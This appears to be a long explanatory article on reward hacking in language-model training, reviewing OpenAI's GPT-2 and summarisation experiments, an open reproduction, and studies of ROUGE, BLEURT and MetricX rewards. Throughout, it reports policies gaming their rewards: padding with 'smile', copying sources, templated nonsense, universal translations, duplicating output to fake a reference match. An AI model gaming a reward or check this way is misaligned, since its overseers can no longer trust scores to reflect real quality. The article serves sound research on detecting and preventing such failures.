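The policies trained on human choices wrote fluent text, with occasional slips such as "He's a good heart man." The paper prints nine continuations from the sentiment policy, and seven contain "smile", "smiled" or "smiling", compared with none of the nine from the original GPT-2. Even after the Vikings have pushed Ailia to the floor, "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back." Nine samples aren't many, but this looks like a readable version of the same behavior. The policy seems to have learned to use a word that raises the score, while the penalty makes it build a sentence around that word.

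Labelers preferred this policy to the one trained on the review classifier in 77% of contexts. The losing policy was apparently the fluent one trained with the penalty, since its samples appear in the comparison. The result therefore shows that 5,000 relevant human choices made a better reward than a classifier built from product reviews. It doesn't show that a reward model trained on human choices would give gibberish low scores, because the paper reports no run that used such a model without the penalty. The review classifier was trained on complete reviews but scored fiction, so that mismatch may explain part of its failure. The argument about comparisons of fluent text gives a reason to expect similar failures from a reward model trained on human choices, but these samples don't prove it.

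### One listener and 7,000 pairs of tunes

The closest thing to that missing test used OpenAI's published code to write music. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes experiments from November 2019 to January 2020, in which one person listened to pairs of short tunes and chose the better one. The tunes were in ABC notation, which writes music as letters and numbers, so GPT-2 could produce them as text. After about 7,400 ratings and 23 rounds of training, the policy was no better than the model it started from. In a blind test, the experimenter preferred its tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons.

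During training, the policy kept collapsing into repetition. A typical collapsed tune has a title and a key, then the same note repeated until it runs out of space. The experimenter had loosened the KL constraint from a target of 6 nats to 25, and suspected that this had caused the collapses. When the experimenter moved the target back towards OpenAI's setting, training stayed steady for a long time but then collapsed all at once.

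The experimenter listed typical repetitive passages, and a script marked any tune that contained one as the loser. These automatic ratings brought the data to about 25,500 comparisons, but the reward model apparently still didn't learn that exact repetition was bad, so the lack of bad examples can't be the whole explanation here.

The penalty may have been weak against this particular failure. Language models tend to fall into loops even without reinforcement learning, and after twenty identical notes the reference model likely assigns a high probability to another. Each further note then adds very little to the penalty.

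One failed project is weak evidence. The experimenter mainly blames having too few ratings, but also mentions that each pair consisted of unrelated tunes, whereas OpenAI's labelers compared continuations of the same passage. The automatic ratings may also have taught the reward model to look for broken notation rather than good music. The rule about full stops was also left on for a time. ABC tunes rarely contain full stops, so every tune scored −1 and the policy had nothing to learn from.

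### The reversed reward

Ziegler and colleagues report that, while reorganizing their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward in one of the OpenAI runs. They write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write the most negative text it could while staying close to natural language. The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem when training had finished.

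The account above comes from the paper, but neither of two possible explanations of the bug fits it. If the bug had flipped only the score r, the penalty would still have worked and the text would have stayed coherent. If it had flipped r and the penalty once each, the policy would have been rewarded for moving away from natural language and would have produced gibberish.

The usual reconstruction, which Writer gives in the video script about the incident, is that the penalty changed sign twice because the code used one reversed quantity in both the penalty and the combined reward. Negating the combined reward turns r − βk into −r + βk, where k is the penalized log-ratio. Reversing the penalty as well gives −r − βk. This fits the paper's remark about incoherent text if "the reward" there means the combined reward. Writer suggests that somebody may have deleted a single minus sign, but adds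 that OpenAI has never revealed the details.

Some invented scores show the difference, with β at 0.1:

| Text | r | k | Intended: r − βk | Negated: −r + βk | Penalty flipped back: −r − βk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 1 | 4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Explicit sentence | −3 | 8 | −3.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Gibberish | −3 | 60 | −9 | 9 | −3 |

The cheerful sentence scores highest under the intended reward. Gibberish scores highest when the sign of the whole reward is flipped, and the explicit sentence scores highest when the penalty's sign is then flipped back.

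The script also describes a feedback loop in which labelers kept giving the explicit text low ratings and the bug rewarded the model for each one. That could have happened, since the team collected new labels during some runs, but the paper doesn't say whether this run was one of them. The paper suggests that labelers should have had something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production.

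Ziegler and colleagues call the outcome "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The penalty had kept the text fluent, as it usually does, but it does not ensure that the reward favors the intended output. Fluent output is therefore poor evidence that training is going well.

### Summarisers that copied

The team also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human comparisons for each. These policies also learned an exploit, but it produced readable text. Sentences copied whole from the source made up 71% of the sentences in the Reddit summaries and 98% of those in the news summaries.

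Labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries to summaries written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Some of the human summaries were weak. For a long post about the musician Emma Blackery, the human summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic", while the policy copied four sentences almost word for word. Labelers liked the policy's summaries less than those of a program that copied the first three sentences of the source, which beat the policy 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

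OpenAI's post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), offers two explanations. The first is that the labelers' instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries made only claims that the source supported, compared with 6 of 30 on each for the original GPT-2.

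But the researchers thought the human summaries were also accurate and captured the overall message better. Their second explanation is that labelers wanted to work fast, and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". On this account, the reward model predicted the labelers' choices well enough, but those choices weren't what the researchers wanted. Lambert explains flattery the same way.

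The news policy was somewhat selective in what it copied. It began its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Fully charged:". The researchers don't attribute this to the reward model, because the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings. The copying may also be fragile, since Hugging Face found summary training brittle and had trouble reproducing the behavior even though the reward went up.

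The KL penalty did little to discourage copying, because GPT-2 sometimes copied even before this training. OpenAI found that about 8% of the sentences in GPT-2's news summaries were copied from the article, and that training raised this to 97.5%. If the policy copies the sentences that GPT-2 would have copied, making each one that much more likely adds log(0.975/0.083), or about 2.5 nats, to the KL divergence. With the penalty coefficient β of 0.1 that OpenAI used for news, this lowers the reward by about 0.25, a quarter of the standard deviation of the scores of GPT-2's ordinary summaries.

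## Reddit summaries under increasing optimisation, 2020

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a policy trains hard against a reward model built from human choices, which the company's 2019 paper hadn't reported. They trained a range of summarising policies against one such reward model, some much harder than others, and had people judge the summaries. With light training, people liked the summaries more. With heavier training they liked them less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. One of the most heavily trained policies wrote broken English full of stock phrases.

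### How the team set up the comparison

People on Reddit often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The researchers collected about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and about two thirds of them were about relationships. The policies were GPT-3-style models with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, which first learned to imitate the posters' summaries.

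To avoid the labeling problems of 2019, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. Without seeing the post, labelers had to write what each of two summaries seemed to mean before comparing them. Gibberish would be rated poorly under this procedure, so careless labeling is unlikely to be the reason if the reward model later overrated gibberish.

The labelers made 64,832 comparisons, which the team collected in large batches. The team updated the reward model only between policy training runs, whereas Ziegler and colleagues updated theirs during some runs.

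For the experiment on optimisation, the researchers used an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 47,000 of the comparisons. They trained policies against it with different values of β, the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

### Rising predictions and falling preference

The reward model's scores can be used to predict the results of these comparisons. If a policy's summary scores 3 and the poster's scores 0, the reward model predicts that labelers will choose the policy's summary σ(3), or 95%, of the time. The researchers could therefore plot predicted and actual preference on the same scale.

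Predicted and actual preference both rose at first. As the penalty got weaker, actual preference fell behind the prediction and then declined. Stiennon and colleagues report that the reward model eventually became "anti-correlated with human preferences", meaning that people tended to prefer policies with lower predicted preference.

According to OpenAI's page about the work, the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the posters' summaries. That level is a rough guide to how far the scores could be trusted, because the reward model had few good examples above it to learn from.

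Three of the policies, trained with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the starting model. The policy whose nonsense appears in the paper's appendix was 250 nats away, which must have required a far weaker penalty. Dividing 250 nats by the maximum of 48 tokens gives 5.2 nats per token, so on average the policy made each token it wrote about 180 (e^5.2) times as probable as the starting model did. The team's final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which trained against a later reward model, had a divergence of 18 nats, and the same calculation gives a factor of only about 1.5.

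Training against a learned reward worked, provided that it stopped early enough. Labelers preferred that final policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times its size that had only learned to imitate people. That policy used β = 0.05, as did the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

### A man who wants to try gymnastics

One of the posts is by an athletic 28-year-old who surfs and snowboards. He wants to learn gymnastics and asks whether he has left it too late. Here is the overoptimised policy's summary, divided into six parts:

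| Part of the summary | Relation to the post |
|---|---|
| "28yo dude" | Correct |
| "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" | Gymnastics is correct, but he isn't stubbornly putting it off |
| "citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" | He is interested, but he gives no logistical reasons |
| "negatively effecting long term fitness progress" | Invented |
| "both personally and academically thoght wise?" | Invented; he doesn't mention studying |
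| "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls" | There is no policy, and he asks for no such change |

The first half of the summary contains the accurate details, which are the man's age, his sex and his interest in gymnastics. The second half contains almost nothing from the post and instead adds emphasis through a harm, two areas of life it affects, two swear words and a plea.

"Postponees" isn't a word, and nothing connects it to "start pursuing". "Effecting" should be "affecting". "Want change" has no subject and no "to". "Academically thoght wise" stacks two adverbs and makes no sense. Even so, a reader can tell that a 28-year-old man has some problem with starting gymnastics. The paper describes the samples as long, poor and full of oddities, but says they "do still reflect the rough gist of the post".

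Much of the text is the same in other samples. Eight of them, about subjects from a broken fridge to a secretive girlfriend, contain "despite", a triple question mark, "negatively effecting" and some form of "thoght wise". Six contain "stubbornly", and six mention a compromise somebody has tried. In the sample about the fridge, the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The misspellings also recur, so they aren't random. The policy seems to have learned a template with a few gaps for the people and things in each post.

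Summaries that follow the template often get the facts wrong. In one case, a poster complains that his girlfriend hides what she does on social networks, but the policy describes her as "obsessively snooping through personal stuff". In another, somebody has left a password on a work computer, and the person's replacement spends all day watching Netflix. The policy writes that an employee "stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons", which reuses the word "replacement" but no longer refers to a person.

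### Where the phrases may have come from

These summaries keep to the subject of each post, unlike GPT-2's cheerful gibberish in 2019, which was identical for every prompt. The reward is probably why. Labelers had compared summaries for how well they captured a particular post, so the reward model learned to reward relevance. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their final reward models with a post's real title and a random one as summaries, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the real title higher 97% of the time. It did just as well when the random title came from the same forum. Text that ignored the post would have scored badly, so the policy had to include something from each post.

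The plea for help also has a plausible source. The labelers' instructions asked whether a summary served the same purpose as the post, and many of the posts ask for advice. A reward model could easily learn that requests for help are good in general. The researchers tested this on r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. They took the posters' summaries and added "What should I do?" to the end. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the altered version 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one did so about a quarter of the time. The nonsense came from training against a predecessor of the smaller model, and seven of the eight samples end with some version of "pls" or "pls halp". (The eighth may too.)

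The length limit may explain the missing small words. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies soon learned to write summaries of the maximum length. After that, a policy could add material only by leaving something else out. "My" and "the" take up tokens without adding content, like the function words that add no reward in the toy model. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain "thoght wise", which also takes up tokens.

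### Good results on ordinary summaries

The researchers also tested their final reward models on pairs of summaries where one was meant to be better. In one test, they changed a summary by swapping the person who did something with the person it was done to. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, and the smaller model did so 92.9% of the time. In another test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries. The larger model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

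The reward model was much worse than people at recognising improvements that made a summary shorter. It preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. (An appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model chose the improved version about as often as people did, 89.2% of the time compared with 88.6%.

A larger reward model can fix some weaknesses and still have others. The larger model was better than the smaller one at recognising reversed roles and unnecessary pleas for advice, but worse at recognising repetition. Given a post's title and the same title written twice, the smaller model preferred the single title 85% of the time and the larger one only 58%, not far above chance.

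On real summaries, the larger reward model was about as reliable as a labeler. For pairs written by the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, it agreed with labelers 70% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 71% of the time. For pairs written by the final policy of the same size, both rates fell, to 62% and 60% respectively, presumably because the summaries were closer in quality. A developer could not have predicted nonsense such as "thoght wise" from these figures.

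### Why that accuracy didn't prevent the nonsense

None of the artificial tests compared a grammatical summary with an ungrammatical one. Both summaries in the role-reversal test are fluent, so it doesn't show whether the reward model penalizes bad grammar. The closest to a test of form put whole sentences in the wrong order, and the larger reward model preferred the correct order about 76% of the time.

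The training data for the reward model in the optimisation experiment also included very little text from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Of roughly 47,000 comparisons, only about 2,600 included a summary from such a policy, and all of those summaries came from a single policy that had moved just 1.8 nats. The other summaries were written by people or by models that imitated people, or were picked from those models' outputs by best-of-n selection. At 250 nats, the policy in the experiment was writing text that those models would essentially never produce.

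An accuracy figure also counts all of the reward model's mistakes equally, but training amplifies the ones that give bad summaries high scores. Suppose the starting policy writes one badly overrated summary in every 10,000. A test on a thousand summaries will probably include none. A training run in this work sampled a million summaries, so even an unchanged policy would write about a hundred overrated ones. Training reinforces these, so a mistake that hardly changes the accuracy figure can end up affecting almost every summary the policy writes.

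Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by only about 1.8. Neither figure measures how quickly the model improves on text that nobody has compared.

For the final reward models, the team collected comparisons of summaries from the newer policies. About 12,000 of the added comparisons included summaries from the three policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The final policies, at 14 and 18 nats, were within that range, which is a good reason to trust their scores. But the comparisons included nothing from the policy at 250 nats, and a policy optimised that far against the final reward model might have found a different template.

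### The same collapse in an open reproduction

In 2024, Hugging Face published an open reproduction of the summarisation work, led by Shengyi Huang. The researchers used OpenAI's comparisons but started from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, running each size four times and changing only the random seed. They set the penalty to β = 0.05, as in OpenAI's final runs.

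Most of the results matched OpenAI's, with larger models writing better summaries. But two of the runs with the smallest model reached divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. In both, the policy had learned to leave out the spaces between words. One summary begins "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia(atleastonce)" and ends "Opinionsandadvicewouldbegreatlyappreciated".

Unlike "thoght wise", this makes sense once a reader puts the spaces back. The researchers don't explain why it scored well. Dropping the spaces probably didn't save room, because the space before a word is usually part of the word's token in these vocabularies. The text ends with a polite request for advice. A different team with a different starting model had also ended up with a policy that asked for help, which fits the idea that the habit came from the comparisons. But one sample is weak evidence, and this poster may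 really have wanted advice.

Both runs included the penalty. At β = 0.05, it lowers the reward by 2.5 points at a divergence of 50 nats and by 4.25 points at 85 nats. Both runs still finished with higher rewards after the penalty, so their reward model scores must have risen by more than the penalty subtracted. Anyone choosing a policy by its final reward would have chosen one of these.

The researchers discovered the problem by asking GPT-3.5 to compare the policies' summaries with the posters' own. It preferred the summaries from those two policies less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best of the largest policies. GPT-3.5 is a weaker check than the human labelers of 2020, but people would hardly have rated text without spaces any higher.

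The smallest reward model agreed with human labelers 63% of the time, not far below the 67% and 69% of the two larger ones. But it agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, while the larger models reached 73% and 77%. Checking against GPT-3.5 therefore exposed a problem that accuracy on the human comparisons mostly hid. The same β had also led to 18 nats in OpenAI's run with a model of similar size, so a value's safety in one project was weak evidence that it would be safe in another.

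### Word overlap as the alternative

Overoptimisation also happens with rewards that aren't learned. For years, the standard automatic score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Other researchers had trained summarisers to raise their ROUGE scores and found that quality suffered. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare ROUGE with their reward models. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from a 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model, and labelers compared the summary that each measure scored highest with the poster's own.

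Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and its best result was substantially worse than any reward model's. ROUGE also agreed with labelers less often as the summaries improved, falling from about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models to about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the final policy. The larger reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on the final policy's summaries.

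The exact divergence for best-of-n is up to 1 nat below the limit of log n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n with n = 2,048 moves 6.6 nats from the starting model, and reaching 250 nats would take about e^251 drafts. PPO moved further than best-of-n to reach the same average reward, yet labelers judged the summaries about equally good. Over that range, at least, a policy's reward was a better guide to the quality of its summaries than its distance from the starting model.

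## Translation and summarisation scores used as rewards, 2017–2023

Before RLHF was applied to chatbots, researchers trained summarisation and translation models to raise automatic scores. Most of these scores were meant for grading finished text, and several of the training runs produced models that wrote broken language. These failures are easier to diagnose than a chatbot's because the scores are simpler and, in some experiments, the researchers introduced the flaw themselves.

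### A summariser trained on word overlap

ROUGE is the word-overlap score that did worse than OpenAI's learned rewards in 2020. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that a summary shares with a human-written reference. If m words match, the summary has c words and the human reference has r, the usual form of the score is

F = 2m / (c + r)

Suppose the reference is "Button missed the race after his engine failed". The sentence "Engine trouble kept Button out of the race" shares four of its eight words with the reference, so it scores 8/16, or 0.50. All six words in the fragments "Button. The race. After his. Failed." match, so they score 12/14, or 0.86. Another version, ROUGE-L, counts only the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Under ROUGE-L, the sentence has three matches and drops to 0.38, while the fragments still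 score 0.86.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used ROUGE-L as a reward for summarising news articles. Their network first learned to imitate human summaries. In the reinforcement learning stage, it wrote two summaries of each article, one by random sampling and one by always taking the most probable next word. The update made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score, and less probable if it had the lower score.

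People then rated the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary. The ROUGE scores in this table are multiplied by 100:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The summariser with the best ROUGE scores was by far the least readable. One of its summaries is of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed a Grand Prix because of a mechanical fault. It opens with two good sentences taken almost word for word from the article, then turns into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It ends with "In" and "And", each followed by stray full stops. This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary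 of the same article.

The most common fault was short, cut-off sentences near the end, which the scoring formula may explain. Adding a word raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is greater than half the current score, or about one in five at a score of 0.39. "In" and "and" are likely to match a word in a human summary of about 50 words, and the full stops don't lower the score because the standard ROUGE program ignores punctuation.

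Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, as the reward. The resulting summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

To fix this, they kept some imitation in the training loss, as in the last row of the table. This made the summaries readable but not accurate. The mixed model's summary of the same article includes "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but false. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) similarly suggests that a system optimizing ROUGE may lose what it learned about language through imitation.

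### Three routes to a wrong reward

ROUGE is a fixed formula, and nobody expected it to recognise good grammar. A learned reward could in principle do so. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, describe three ways in which it can still end up rating bad text highly:

1. Labelers make the same mistake on a whole group of examples. If careless labelers mark every long paragraph as effective negotiation, the reward model will favor long paragraphs, including nonsensical ones.
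2. The choice of texts or labelers is biased. Suppose every translation containing "united nations" in the reward data happens to be good. A translator trained on that reward might write the phrase almost every time, "surrounded by some gibberish". No individual label has to be wrong for this to happen.
3. The reward data leave out some kinds of text. The score for such text is then a matter of luck, as with the ungrammatical strings that no labeler ever compared.

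The "united nations" translator is hypothetical, but the team tested each route experimentally. They used Sudoku for controlled tests. A program can check whether a finished grid, written as a string of 81 digits, obeys the rules. The generator received the first 36 to 80 digits and had to write the rest. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the whole grid was valid. This let the researchers plant a flaw in the classifier's training data and count how often the generator used it. They then looked for naturally occurring flaws in translation and summarisation data.

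### Wrong labels

To imitate systematic mislabeling, Pang and colleagues took a million grids, half of them valid, and labeled 500 of the invalid ones as valid. Those 500 grids, 0.05% of the data, were the only ones that ended in 7.

The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids. But when the researchers gave it 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them. The test could hardly have revealed this, because its labels came from the same data and contained the same mistake, so accepting an invalid grid that ended in 7 counted as correct.

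A generator that only imitated the grids labeled valid, including the 500 bad ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. When the researchers trained it against the classifier instead, about 85% of its grids soon ended in 7. The share of valid grids stayed below 15%, even though the average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that over 80% were valid.

This is the only experiment in the paper on mislabeling, so there is no natural example to set beside it.

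### Biased data

In the next Sudoku experiment, the invalid grids in the reward data were random. Nine random digits almost always include a repeat, so 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated digit among their last nine, which form the bottom row. Valid grids never have a repeat there, so a classifier could do very well by checking only the bottom row, and this one was 99.9% accurate.

During the first 1,500 steps of training, 91% of the generator's grids had no repeat in the last nine digits (the bottom row), but 93% of those were invalid. The generator didn't improve further because it had little more reward to gain. On average, a grid with a repeat in the bottom row earned 0.67, an invalid grid without one earned 0.983, and a valid grid earned 0.999. Getting the bottom row right therefore raised the reward by about 0.31, while getting the rest of the grid right added only 0.016.

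The natural flaws appeared in Chinese-to-English translation. The team trained a network on a high-quality dataset in which expert annotators had marked up to five serious errors in each translation. The network estimated the probability that each token was free of errors, and the translator's reward was the sum of these probabilities. This reward is similar to the toy model's, which gives points for each word, except that a token's points depend on the surrounding text.

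Annotators had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked, presumably because translators mostly used them where they belonged. After training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU, a standard score for translations that counts overlapping words and phrases, was 23.1 for the original translator and at most 21.0 for the trained ones.

In another run, the word was "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the reward data and was unmarked in about 95% of its uses. In a sentence about countries reporting the spread of the Zika virus, the trained translator wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". Its translation of a sentence about parents complaining on Facebook ended "the many persons have been able to conduct attention".

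These are real examples of the "united nations" hypothetical, in which an approved word appears in a sentence that makes little sense. All three samples in the paper contain "been able to conduct", so the translator had apparently learned a template, much as OpenAI's summariser had with "stubbornly postponees". In another run, the translator favoured "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning one such phrase would lead the translator to another, perhaps one harder to spot.

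### Text unlike the reward data

In the last Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's training data, valid or not, ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but it accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings, which it had not been trained on. The generator's average reward again rose above 0.8, though fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

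One case arose naturally in work on AgreeSum, a task in which a summary has to be true of every article in a group. The reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to an article and was 79% accurate. The shortest summary in the classifier's data was seven tokens long, but after training, more than 90% of the generator's summaries had at most two tokens. Summaries that short can hardly contradict an article, so the classifier may have been right to rate them as faithful, but they are useless. Many reward models lead a policy to pad its output, whereas here the lack of very short summaries in the data led the policy to shorten it.

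The other natural case used BLEURT, a network trained on human ratings to compare a translation with a reference translation. Repetitive or long translations were very rare in that training data. Repeats made up more than 40% of the three-token sequences in only 58 of 247,157 translations, and only 0.01% of the translations were longer than 180 tokens.

Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translator with BLEURT as the reward and examined its translations of long inputs. Early in training, very repetitive translations averaged 42.7 on BLEURT and those with little repetition averaged 42.3, so BLEURT was not penalising repetition. Repetition increased as training continued, while the translator's average BLEURT score on the whole test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5. One translation, of a talk about fictional orphans, includes "and he was a parent, and a parent, and then" before repeating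 "you know" over and over.

All of these runs included a KL penalty, weighted by β. In the ellipsis experiment β was 0.1, and the repetition persisted at the larger values the team tried. But in most of the experiments the team chose the β that gave the highest reward, which would often favour a generator that exploited the reward model. The generators were also small, with 43,000 parameters for Sudoku and 40 to 80 million for translation. The team aimed to show that these failures can happen with reasonable settings and did not estimate how often they do.

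### One translation for every sentence

BLEURT had a worse flaw when translating into German. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translators on several automatic scores to see what each would encourage. They used minimum risk training, a relative of policy-gradient methods. The translator lists 12 candidate translations of a sentence, a score compares each with the reference, and training lowers

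risk = the sum over candidates of (probability of the candidate) × (loss of the candidate)

A low score means a high loss, so the translation model reduces its expected loss by moving probability towards candidates that score well. The formula includes no penalty for output that departs from ordinary language.

A model trained on BLEURT scores to translate English news into German began producing a hotel review. The review starts "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens", roughly "location of the hotel was basically excellent". It then praises the staff as "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word that combines "help" and "helpful", and repeats both points in slightly different words. The model produced this exact text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version with one extra capital letter for another 386, so the two versions made up 36% of its output.

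BLEURT compares a translation only with the reference and never uses the source sentence. Yan's team tried the review against references that had nothing to do with it, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1:

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| "a" | 0.90 |
| "123" | 0.87 |
| "May the sunshine always be with you." | 0.83 |

A universal translation is a text that BLEURT scores highly whatever reference translation it is compared with. It is the extreme case, where the reward depends on the response but not the prompt. OpenAI's 2019 sentiment policy also found one string for every prompt, but its reward only measured whether the text was cheerful, whereas BLEURT is designed to measure whether two texts mean the same thing.

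Yan and colleagues traced the subject matter to the translator's training data, which contains many hotel reviews. Sentences like "The room was clean and comfortable" appear often in it, so the translator could easily produce similar ones, which training then reinforced. This doesn't explain why BLEURT scored such sentences highly. The team suggests that BLEURT's training data, which included machine-made examples derived from similar corpora, had the same bias, but didn't test this.

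BARTScore failed in a different way. It scores text using the probabilities that a language model called BART assigns to it, so repetition can score well because it is easy to predict. A German-to-English translation model trained with this score as its reward produced "Mallorca!" over and over. When the team changed the score to measure how well the translation predicted the reference, training instead produced universal suffixes, which are endings that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

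### Which scores resisted

The team tested six scores on translation in both directions between English and German, Chinese and Finnish. These are the results for English to German, measured at the point where the score used for training was highest:

| Score used for training | Change in that score | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% |
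| UniTE | +19% | −32% | +3% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% |

(Falls of more than 100% mean that a score went from positive to negative. Training on BLEU itself changed nothing, because the team had already used BLEU to choose the starting translator.)

BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of their embeddings, never led to a collapse. Neither did COMET or UniTE, which, like BLEURT, learned from human ratings. The translation models trained on them scored lower on BLEU in every language pair, and the team suggests they may have paraphrased the reference more freely. No human judged these translations, so mild exploitation of the metrics could also explain part of the drop.

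The resistant scores were also tested less. In English to German, BERTScore peaked after 100 training steps, COMET after 550 and UniTE after 400 to 600, depending on its inputs, while BLEURT kept rising for 5,750. COMET may have universal translations that this training never reached. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which finds a flaw in one score by comparing it with others, would miss any flaw that all of them share.

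BLEURT's failure as a reward depended on the target language. Translation into Chinese collapsed, as it had into German, and BLEU fell by about half for translation into Finnish. For translation into English, BLEU fell by at most 7%, and COMET rose in all three language pairs. This fits the more favorable results in an earlier paper, *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), which describes translators trained on BLEURT to turn German, Russian and Japanese into English. People consistently found that these translators left out less of the source's meaning, even where BLEU fell, although results on overall accuracy were uneven. A developer who had tested only translation into English would have had good reason to trust BLEURT as a reward.

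Yan's team tried two remedies on the English-to-German case. One was to train the model partly to imitate the reference translations, as Paulus's team had done in 2017. With imitation weighted at 0.4 or 0.6, the collapse disappeared, BLEU held steady and the learned scores still improved.

The other approach was to combine BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, so that a text had to score well on both. To check for universal translations, the researchers measured the entropy of the test outputs. Human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the value for 3,003 different sentences. The translator trained on BLEURT alone had 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common outputs. With either combination, the entropy returned to 11.55 bits.

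Varied output alone is weak evidence of recovery, since GPT-2 also produced varied gibberish once it had an entropy bonus. But the other scores recovered too, with the combination of BLEURT and COMET raising both COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%. COMET and UniTE are not fully independent, because they start from the same pretrained network and tend to move together.

### Translators since 2024

Developers now train large language models to translate, often using learned scores that need no reference translation. These scores allow training on languages with few human translations, but they remove one check on the output. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) directly penalizes output in the wrong language and translations whose length relative to the source falls outside the usual range.

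Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, show how bad the results can be without such penalties. They trained LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, with GRPO and a small KL penalty. The reward was MetricX, one of the best scores available for judging a translation from its source alone. They then added a language check, which gives the lowest possible reward to any text in the wrong language, and a word-matching score:

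| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 |

Here spBLEU is a version of BLEU for many languages, and the human translations averaged 62 tokens.

MetricX scores translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. When the request was for Chinese, it gave −2.4 to a Korean translation and −3.1 to an English paraphrase of the English source. Both texts are fluent, so a grammar test would not have caught this exploit.

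Another exploit relied on the fact that MetricX takes the translation and an optional reference in the same string. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to write its translation, add a label and write the same translation again. MetricX apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly. The small model repeated its translation this way in 100% of cases, though larger models did not.

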